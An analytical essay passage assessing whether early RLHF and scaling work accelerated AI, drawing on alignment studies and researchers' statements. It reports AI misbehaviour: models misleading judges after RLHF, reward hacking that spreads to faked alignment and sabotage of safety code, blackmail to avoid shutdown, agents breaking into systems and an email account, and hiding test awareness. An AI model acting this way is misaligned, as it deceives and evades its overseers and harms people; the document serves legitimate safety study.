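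Spending figures give Christiano's argument more support. Training GPT-3 took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at $2 an hour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $22 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020, nearly 4,000 times as much. By 2025 it was spending $91 billion a year, and in February 2026 it planned to spend $175–185 billion that year. Even if one training run takes only 1% of that budget, Alphabet could make that run at most about 100 times larger without raising the total. Companies have used up much of the room they had in 2020 for a sudden jump in spending, partly because of the safety researchers' work on scaling.

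### An argument without a stopping point

If better chips make every delay dangerous, the overhang argument is a reason to go faster at any date and from any starting speed. Altman did expect that developers would need to slow down at critical junctures, and he wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. But he didn't name a capability or a date at which developers should slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to an oil company that does nothing differently now but promises to get everything right at some unspecified point in the future.

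Under the formula for the value of a delay, going faster makes sense only while a later period is much more valuable and the speed-up makes that period longer. It stops making sense once developers reach the most valuable period, because there is no better period to save time for.

Others reject the trade completely. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead "suicidal" because researchers are too far from solving alignment. If that is true, approaching superintelligence gradually lets people see the danger more clearly but doesn't help them avoid it. The value of extra months with advanced models depends on whether researchers can use that time to find a solution.

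### What Christiano said about OpenAI's reasoning

In a 2022 online discussion of OpenAI's strategy, before ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that the hardware overhang seemed in hindsight to have been real. He guessed that it mattered more than all the direct work the AI safety community would have done if slower progress five years earlier had given it more time. Defenders of OpenAI could quote this as a concession that its early speed had helped.

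But Christiano also wrote that OpenAI had sped up AI to a meaningful extent, and that this was a significant downside it had not adequately considered. Another participant asked how he could think the overhang effect was so large and also say that the argument had been wrong even before GPT-3. He replied that he had compared only two effects, and that the slowing of later progress because AI is expensive mattered more than a few extra years of the safety work people were doing in 2017. He thought other downsides of going faster were larger still, such as the safety community having less time to grow.

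A small field needs years to train people, set up organisations and persuade universities to take it seriously. Governments also need time. In September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT's release, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to be more open about how they handle catastrophic risks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei wants governments to start with transparency laws and build stricter rules on the evidence, even though he expects powerful AI within one or two years. If each step in regulation takes about three years, delaying AI progress by even several months would matter.

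The loss of time to regulate is therefore a good objection to the overhang argument, though governments might have done little with extra years before AI caught their attention. They were free to act on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and did very little.

### ChatGPT as a warning

A separate defence of earlier progress, which doesn't depend on chips, is that ChatGPT showed governments and the public what AI could do. Within a year, Britain had set up an institute to test advanced models and hosted an international summit on AI safety, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks. Christiano considers it plausible that having such a wake-up call a week earlier was good overall.

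An earlier alarm helps only if it gives people more time to prepare before the danger arrives. If a release alerts people *a* weeks sooner but also brings dangerous AI *b* weeks closer, they gain *a* − *b* weeks to prepare. If GPT-4 would have raised the same alarm 15 weeks later, *a* is 15. On Christiano's estimate that *b* is one to four, the world gained 11 to 14 weeks. On Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one.

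Others doubt that the warning came early. One participant in a later discussion argued that if a famous model had come out later, the race would have been slower and the models after it would have come later too. The public would then have been alarmed at about the same level of capability. If so, the release gained no time for preparation.

The early-warning argument works better for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after most of the group had left, than for GPT-3, the model the group did most to build. GPT-3 excited research teams at rival companies in 2020 but made little impression on the public or on governments. An OpenAI researcher later wrote that it had created somewhat of a competitive spirit around large language models, which OpenAI had not predicted.

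### More companies in the race

ChatGPT also drew the attention of investors and competitors, which worried Habryka even more than shorter timelines did. He thought that Microsoft and Google would be much less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both companies were committed to it. Someone replied that large companies often support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that a series of startling products could make voters want regulation. Both effects are plausible, but lawmakers took years to react, while Microsoft and Google did so within weeks.

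New developers also appeared quickly, with Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all founded in 2023. They might have started eventually without ChatGPT, but their arrival makes it harder to believe Altman's claim that short timelines help coordination. One commenter on his statement was willing to accept the claim in principle, as long as companies were really trying to coordinate, but thought releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

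The research did not make the race unavoidable. Christiano noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting attention, although its staff believed demonstrations would help them raise money. He thought critics should object to laboratories deliberately creating hype, not to safety research that makes products more useful. This moves some of the responsibility from the developers of RLHF to the people who released ChatGPT.

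The high cost of training has limited the damage somewhat. Irving told Reed (2026) that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, might be enough to slow AI down. That would be less likely in the world Christiano describes, where training is cheap and many more organisations could pay for a dangerous training run. But Irving also said that none of the company heads wants to hear the argument for slowing down alone.

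### What a week is worth

Christiano also discounts early acceleration because people were doing very little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. OpenAI's safety team had two members in mid-2017, and by 2022 the company had about 30 alignment researchers. If researchers were equally productive in both years, OpenAI did about fifteen times as much alignment work per week in 2022 as in mid-2017. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further and argues that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and achieved little. That is too dismissive, because RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, though most of the field's experiments on language models did come after GPT-3.

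Speeding up AI by a week in 2018 may have removed a week of safety work from 2018 or from much later, depending on what makes safety work grow. If it grows in response to better models, then earlier models bring earlier safety work, and the lost week is near the start, when little work was being done. If it grows with the calendar, because people need years of training and institutions need years to form, then the field has one week less to prepare before AI becomes dangerous. That week is lost from the end, when many more people are working with much better models. By the figures for OpenAI, a week at the end is worth at least fifteen near the start.

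Safety efforts have grown partly in response to AI progress and partly with time. ChatGPT brought people and money into safety research, but training experienced researchers and negotiating treaties take time, however large the latest model is. The low value of a week in 2018 therefore excuses only part of the acceleration, mainly because of Christiano's own remark about the safety community's growth.

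In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless developers slow down, and argued that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until their security improves. A week now could therefore be one of the last fifty before superintelligence, whereas in 2018 more than 400 weeks remained before that interview. Researchers can also use time gained now to test the systems that worry them, or closely related ones. Irving adds that a short pause shortly before superintelligence could let developers switch to safer algorithms even if those ran two to ten times slower, which companies in a race would find hard to accept.

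Someone can therefore defend acceleration in 2018 and oppose it in 2026 without contradiction. In 2018, gaming funded better chips, few people worked on safety, and a more valuable period lay ahead. In 2026, AI funds the chips, many more people can use the time, and the valuable period has probably begun. Irving adds that a pause would not leave the economy idle, because people have barely learned to use existing models. He calls this a "product overhang" and thinks it reduces the economic loss from slowing down.

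## What safety research gained from this work

More time to prepare is useful only if safety researchers can make progress, and defenders of the early work say it helped them do so. They say RLHF corrected much of the ordinary misbehaviour of language models and provided components for more ambitious safety methods. They also say large models let researchers study real failures, which they previously had to imagine. These claims are all at least partly true, but the benefits would be worth much less if RLHF corrected only the faults that people can already see.

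### Better everyday behaviour

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT showed that RLHF made a model follow instructions better and make up facts less often, and other kinds of training have since improved models further. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment failures at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). He compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want if each could think for longer and know more, and said the choice was close but he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models.

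Christiano points out that much of the older work on alignment was necessary only if learning from human judgement took far too much data. The 2017 RLHF experiments showed how few comparisons it took, so researchers could stop worrying about that. This gain came early and did not depend on chatbots becoming popular. Someone in a later online discussion recalled that, a decade earlier, people could not see how anyone would write human values into a reward function. By the time of that discussion, people took it for granted that companies would train AI on human feedback.

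### What RLHF cannot fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collected the known faults of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method, though they acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp.

| Problem | Their verdict | Example |
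|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative raters | Tractable | About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25–34 |
| Careless mistakes | Tractable | Raters who earn a fee per example gain by cutting corners |
| Malicious raters | Tractable | A rater could reward harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears |
| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | People with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries |
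| Raters whom a model can fool | Fundamental | A confident wrong answer can earn a better rating |
| Cost against quality | Fundamental | Long conversations are expensive to rate, so RLHF tends to work less well in them |

Chatbots trained with RLHF had still leaked private information, made things up and given in to users who found ways around their restrictions.

Little in the catalogue would have surprised Christiano or Irving, who had proposed amplification and debate to deal with such problems. It was a stronger warning to companies, which had made RLHF their main way of preparing chatbots for release before anyone had a proven way to help human evaluators.

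### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, seems like an obvious result of training on approval. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to predict this and the policy learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises evidence for the first step from Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds on this explanation and proposes a change to the training objective that stops a model from becoming more agreeable during preference training.

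But preference training may not be where most sycophancy begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One of their tests looks at advice, for example whether a model validates someone whom readers of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong. These are the average rates of sycophancy on that test:

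| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came with supervised fine-tuning. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

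This is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only cause of flattery, but human preferences could still be responsible. The three models learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method rather than RLHF. Fine-tuning data for open models also often includes answers written by commercial chatbots that have already had preference training, and a new model could learn flattery by imitating those answers.

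Other studies disagree about where sycophancy begins, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest a reason. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. That mixes up how much the user's claim influences the model with how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. If a model gives its own answer the probability p(own) and the user's suggestion the probability p(suggested), its lead is:

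gap = ln [p(own) / p(suggested)]

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, for a gap of 1.1. A push of 1.5 is enough to change its answer. If fine-tuning makes the model more confident, with probabilities of 90% and 2%, the gap is 3.8 and the same push does not change its answer. The fine-tuned model looks less sycophantic even though it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

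Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model was already swayed by a claim in the question, and more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But the pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user then objected without giving a reason. Every fine-tuned version gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. So one form of sycophancy comes from pretraining and another from later training, which includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

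In 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF had not solved sycophancy and could make it worse in some cases. They added that nobody knew how much sycophancy RLHF caused. Newer experiments have reduced that uncertainty but have not changed the conclusion much.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. This is harder for users to catch than flattery, which they can often notice.

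They started with two models of 7 billion parameters that had learned by imitating good examples, and trained them further with RLHF. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five judges with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right.

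| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

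RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time. Although nobody had instructed the models to deceive anyone, the question-answering models had learned to pick evidence selectively or invent it. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests a judge was likely to try.

The experiment's design made this outcome fairly likely. The judges had little time, and the programming model got its full reward for passing the two simplest tests, so it gained nothing from getting harder cases right. But the students' verdicts agreed with this crude reward almost as closely as they agreed with each other, and commercial raters also work under time pressure.

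The result also counts against a claim by Christiano, at least for small models and hurried judges. Critics have argued that RLHF is less safe than imitation. He replied that this is probably false if the models compared are equally useful, though he called the question complicated and wanted experiments. In this experiment, RLHF left the models about as accurate as imitation had but made their mistakes harder to catch.

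Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their detector was nearly perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

### Critics, debaters and written principles

Christiano and Irving had wanted RLHF mainly as a component for methods in which AI helps people judge, so how well those methods later worked is a fair test of their reasoning.

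William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in 2022 that people missed over half of the critical errors, also trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The model had learned by imitation, so this result required a capable language model but not RLHF. OpenAI did use RLHF for CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds mistakes in code. Reviewers with its help did better than unaided reviewers about 60% of the time.

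Debate also has some experimental support. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, chatbots argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on judgements from this project, and the judges in their study were most confused when that reward model was used. The two studies used different models, but the contrast fits Irving's idea that a misleading argument is less dangerous when somebody has a reason to expose it. However, Khan and colleagues used debate only to check answers, while Irving wanted to use it to train models.

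Constitutional AI is the safety method that draws most on RLHF. In Anthropic's original version, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and then rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The second stage is RLHF, except that an AI chooses between answers using the same kind of principle. People still provide the comparisons for helpfulness. Companies can use this method to judge far more answers than people could read. But it can't give the judging model knowledge it lacks, so it helps more with the shortage of human time than with the limits of human understanding.

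Some later safety methods depended on RLHF, while others used it only because it was convenient. All of them needed language models good enough to follow an argument.

### Failures in working systems

For years, people worried about AI danger could only reason about how a powerful system might go wrong, but they can now study some failures, such as reward hacking, in experiments. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims and to cooperate with imaginary criminals. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training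 that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

That experiment required a model that could program. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also depended on a capable model. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Two of the co-authors, Daniel Ziegler and Jeff Wu, had worked on OpenAI's first language experiments with human feedback.

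Some failures now occur outside laboratory experiments. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests required it.

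These incidents give safety researchers something definite to explain, but it would be odd to count them simply as a gain, because a weaker model would not have broken in. Similarly, capable models let researchers study reward hacking but also make it dangerous.

Much of the useful research doesn't need the largest models either. Wen and colleagues used models of 7 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used models of 3 to 8 billion. This weakens the argument that safety researchers had to help advance frontier capabilities to study failures, but doesn't refute it. Developers of small models have borrowed heavily from work on large ones, and some behaviour, such as recognising a test, is easier to study in a model that does it often.

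### Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary RLHF no longer carried over well enough. Nearly all of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models came from chats. That was sufficient while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. In tests with fictional scenarios, some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, and Olah are among the co-authors.

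Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it then resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A set of such examples nearly three times as large | 1% |
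| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Showing the model examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. In one set of examples, a person faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the model had to apply what it learned to its own conduct. This set matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. This extends the approach that began with Constitutional AI.

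When Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model to choose the training examples, the results were worse than the 15% in the table. They think the scores didn't accurately reflect how an agent should behave in such situations. A reward model can't identify good behaviour in circumstances its training never covered, and agents now face many of those.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These gains persisted through further reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. But the researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

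AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude invented training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten, beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of how companies make their models more capable.

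Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results from May, when Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of training to find a few that generalized well. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies models' internal workings, also worries that developers will find it harder to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

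### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF does harm by giving companies and users a false sense of safety. They argue that training on human approval removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train and study models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a deliberately weak judge and check the model's answers with a stronger one, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading people. He argues that if RLHF had not existed, companies would have tried many other quick fixes, and people would have had to work through those before reaching the deeper problems. He also doubts that ugly behaviour pushes companies to find deep solutions. Microsoft's response to Sydney supports him on that point, since the company began by shortening the conversations.

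Wen and colleagues ran almost exactly the weak-judge experiment he described, and learned a lot from it. Yang and Yao and their colleagues were able to compare models before and after preference training only because the developers had published the earlier versions. Companies mostly don't release the untuned versions of their best models, so Christiano's first reply holds much better for their own staff than for outsiders.

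MacDiarmid's experiment also gave direct evidence that RLHF can hide a problem. After the model had learned to cheat and sabotage, the researchers applied ordinary RLHF using chats. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had succeeded. More varied RLHF training worked better, so the problem came partly from the narrow range of situations the training covered.

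Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that training a model directly on a test of its behaviour can reduce misbehaviour on that test without much improving the model's conduct elsewhere, which makes the problem harder for developers to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

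So the critics are right that RLHF can conceal serious faults, and Christiano is right that researchers can find them if they look. In both cases, people at the company that trained the model did look. The danger of false security is greatest when the people deciding on a release rely on conversations like those the model saw in training. Supervised fine-tuning would have the same problem.

### Whether safety researchers should have left RLHF to others

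Someone could accept all of these gains and still think that safety researchers were the wrong people to work on RLHF. A participant in an online discussion made the case for this view without fully endorsing it. In this argument, companies were always going to train AI on human feedback because they want their products to behave as intended, and the reason to worry about advanced AI is that such training won't be enough. Safety researchers were scarce, so they should have left RLHF to product teams and worked on the problems it doesn't solve, such as a system that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want.

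Another participant gave three reasons why safety researchers had worked on human feedback anyway. It seemed better than automatic rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems, and they hoped to move the laboratories' culture towards it. Debate and similar methods needed it as a foundation. It also gave researchers a realistic baseline for judging whether more complicated methods were any better.

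The hope about culture has held up least well. Companies did adopt human feedback, but they have since returned to automatic rewards for mathematics and programming because those work so well. The argument that a foundation and a baseline were needed has held up better. Constitutional AI uses RLHF's training methods, and most of the failures that researchers now study occur in models that have had some training of this kind.

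Christiano wanted a working version whose failures others could study, but he also thinks researchers need practice at turning ideas into working systems. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice, and Christiano thinks this underestimates how far people can get in small steps. Safety researchers who avoided everything that makes AI more useful would have little experience to draw on when they needed to build something difficult.

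These replies rest on the assumption that learning from human judgement can lead to a solution. Christiano accepts that if the approach is hopeless, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. A central question is how likely deceptive alignment is, meaning that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible that this would happen despite simple countermeasures, but that they can't justify 90% confidence instead of 50%. Someone who is 90% confident that it would happen will see far less value in better feedback.

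The benefit also depends on how much later product teams would otherwise have built RLHF. Researchers could not use all of that head start because the more ambitious methods needed larger models than Christiano had expected.

The case for leaving RLHF to others grew stronger as RLHF became more useful to companies. No product depended on it in 2017, but by early 2021 OpenAI had paying customers who wanted a model that followed instructions, which gave the company a strong reason to assign its own product staff to the work. By the time of that discussion, the participant who defended the early work thought safety researchers should not spend much more effort on refining plain human feedback.

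## What the researchers now say about their own work

Christiano still stands behind the early work on RLHF. He published his reasons in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. In a note he added much later, he still called RLHF "great" but thought people overestimated how much it changes a system's behaviour. By late 2026 he was also warning that AI might take over within a year. Amodei, too, now wants developers to slow down. Neither seems to have called their work at OpenAI a mistake.

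### Christiano's defence and what he concedes

Christiano doesn't assume that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he thinks each alignment project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. In 2023 he was most interested in failures too rare or too damaging for a model to learn from, questions whose answers people can't check, and cases where a model seems to have information it doesn't give its users. He also wanted researchers to deliberately create small examples of the failures that could eventually kill people.

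Christiano thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at what people want it to do. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The comparison is fair if a model's usefulness has little to do with its danger, and Christiano believes that RLHF adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous. But critics worry mainly that revenue from useful models pays for larger ones, and the comparison misses this because simplifying taxes doesn't fund later tax increases.

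Christiano concedes two things to the critics. One is that he misjudged when debate and related methods would start giving interesting results. He had expected this to happen with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Outsiders usually put Curie at about 7 billion parameters, so if he meant model size, the methods needed about 700 billion, or four times as many as the largest GPT-3 model had.

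He concludes that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models, because most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF didn't go well on GPT-3. He finds this the most compelling argument that his work achieved little.

The same mistake weakens the safety team's case for building GPT-3 to test human feedback and then debate. Human feedback already worked on models with around a billion parameters, so GPT-3 was much larger than those experiments required, and on Christiano's revised figure it was too small for debate. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2019, and a supporter of scaling could answer that OpenAI should have built a larger model. But the safety team got less from GPT-3's size than it had hoped, while OpenAI's competitors learned just as much from it.

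Christiano thinks the main argument that safety-motivated people caused harm is about their part in training language models, and that RLHF matters much less. He did not accept that argument, but he also conceded that it was a more interesting disagreement than the one over RLHF. The distinction would not entirely clear him, because he worked on early language models too. His guess that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days covers both that work and RLHF.

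### Christiano on OpenAI's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Under OpenAI's commitments to California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model. Christiano posted a version of his announcement for discussion, titled *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*. One reader pointed out that this power doesn't cover training a model or running it inside the company, which create most of the danger.

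Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He gave two main reasons. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research, and he thinks the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the whole period since the transformer was invented. Second, developers train their agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. Researchers had long suspected that this could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it was doing, and Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest the problem is real.

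He described one such incident in Toronto that November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent broke into the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

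Christiano's worry extends beyond human feedback to every kind of reward, including the automatic ones that companies now use for programming. His basic view of RLHF has changed less than his tone. In 2023 he thought that debate and similar methods might align systems somewhat more capable than humans. He also thought that nearly all the arguments for failure applied only above human level, with no way to tell how far above. In 2026 he expects developers to lose control of a superintelligence permanently unless they align it much more robustly. These views are compatible, and the biggest change is that he expects superintelligence sooner. That leaves developers much less time than he once thought to get from systems somewhat more capable than humans to methods that would work on a superintelligence.

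Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out the rest while they are rapidly improving themselves.

On 16 November, ten weeks after the announcement, he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The change from his September figure of 4% is smaller than it sounds, because 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. He had also warned in September that his figures were neither precise nor stable. Still, he did become more worried, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that one reason was the hundreds of mathematical results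 that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He thinks the risk is significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their methods of pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect those methods from theft. If a company's secrets are easy to steal, it can't safely slow down later, because somebody else could take its work and carry on. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have copied most of the work on algorithms. He thinks better security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

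Christiano objects in particular to improving algorithms that spread easily even when nobody steals them. Scaling laws and RLHF were both methods of that kind, and the researchers published them. He doesn't appear to have applied his present standard to that earlier work. He could reasonably say that releasing such ideas did less harm in 2017 than it would now, but critics have made much the same objection to the scaling-law paper for years.

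He admits that few people share his view on stopping. Two days into his Toronto lectures, he predicted that AI itself would instead speed progress up (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

### A "temporary band-aid"

In a report on the Toronto lectures, Field writes that "the researchers" called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", meaning Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures. Field doesn't say which of them used the phrase.

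Both men had the opportunity to say the phrase. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the first evening's subject as what is and isn't working in alignment, with Hinton introducing Christiano's lecture. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the lecture's opening, which warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" but did not yet mention RLHF. The closest statement that Field attributes to one person is Hinton's, that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people intended. The phrase could therefore be Hinton's, or Field's summary of what both men said, so it isn't safe to quote it as Christiano's verdict on his own work.

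If he did say it, he wasn't recanting, because he had always expected the simple version of RLHF to fail eventually.

### Amodei's case for a safety company at the frontier

In the Anthropic founders' filmed conversation, Amodei said that safety and scaling were intertwined and that the group still believes this. Anthropic used the idea to argue that it should exist in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023.

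The argument starts from the claim that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method behaves as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to convince people. Christiano's mistake about debate supports part of this argument, since the method needed larger models than he expected.

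On this view, somebody therefore has to run an organisation that both works with frontier models and puts safety first. Such models are extremely expensive, so in practice the organisation has to raise money and sell products. In *Core Views*, Anthropic acknowledged the obvious danger and wrote that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

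Anthropic's early conduct suggests that its founders had learned something from GPT-3. They generally did not publish research on capabilities, though they had at OpenAI. They had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and released a product only once other public models had nearly caught up. That restraint is about as close as the founders have come to correcting their earlier practice. *Core Views* cites the scaling laws and GPT-3 with some pride, as evidence that the team saw rapid progress coming, but doesn't address whether they helped cause it.

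The rule about releases also has a limited effect. A company that waits until its rivals are close will rarely start a new round of competition, but it will join every round and give its rivals one more strong competitor.

A larger difficulty is what Anthropic would do if alignment turned out to be close to impossible. *Core Views* says that Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm, and that the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic also promised to act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. These are serious commitments, but keeping them could mean arguing against the company's own products, and the people best placed to find the evidence would also have the most to lose from it.

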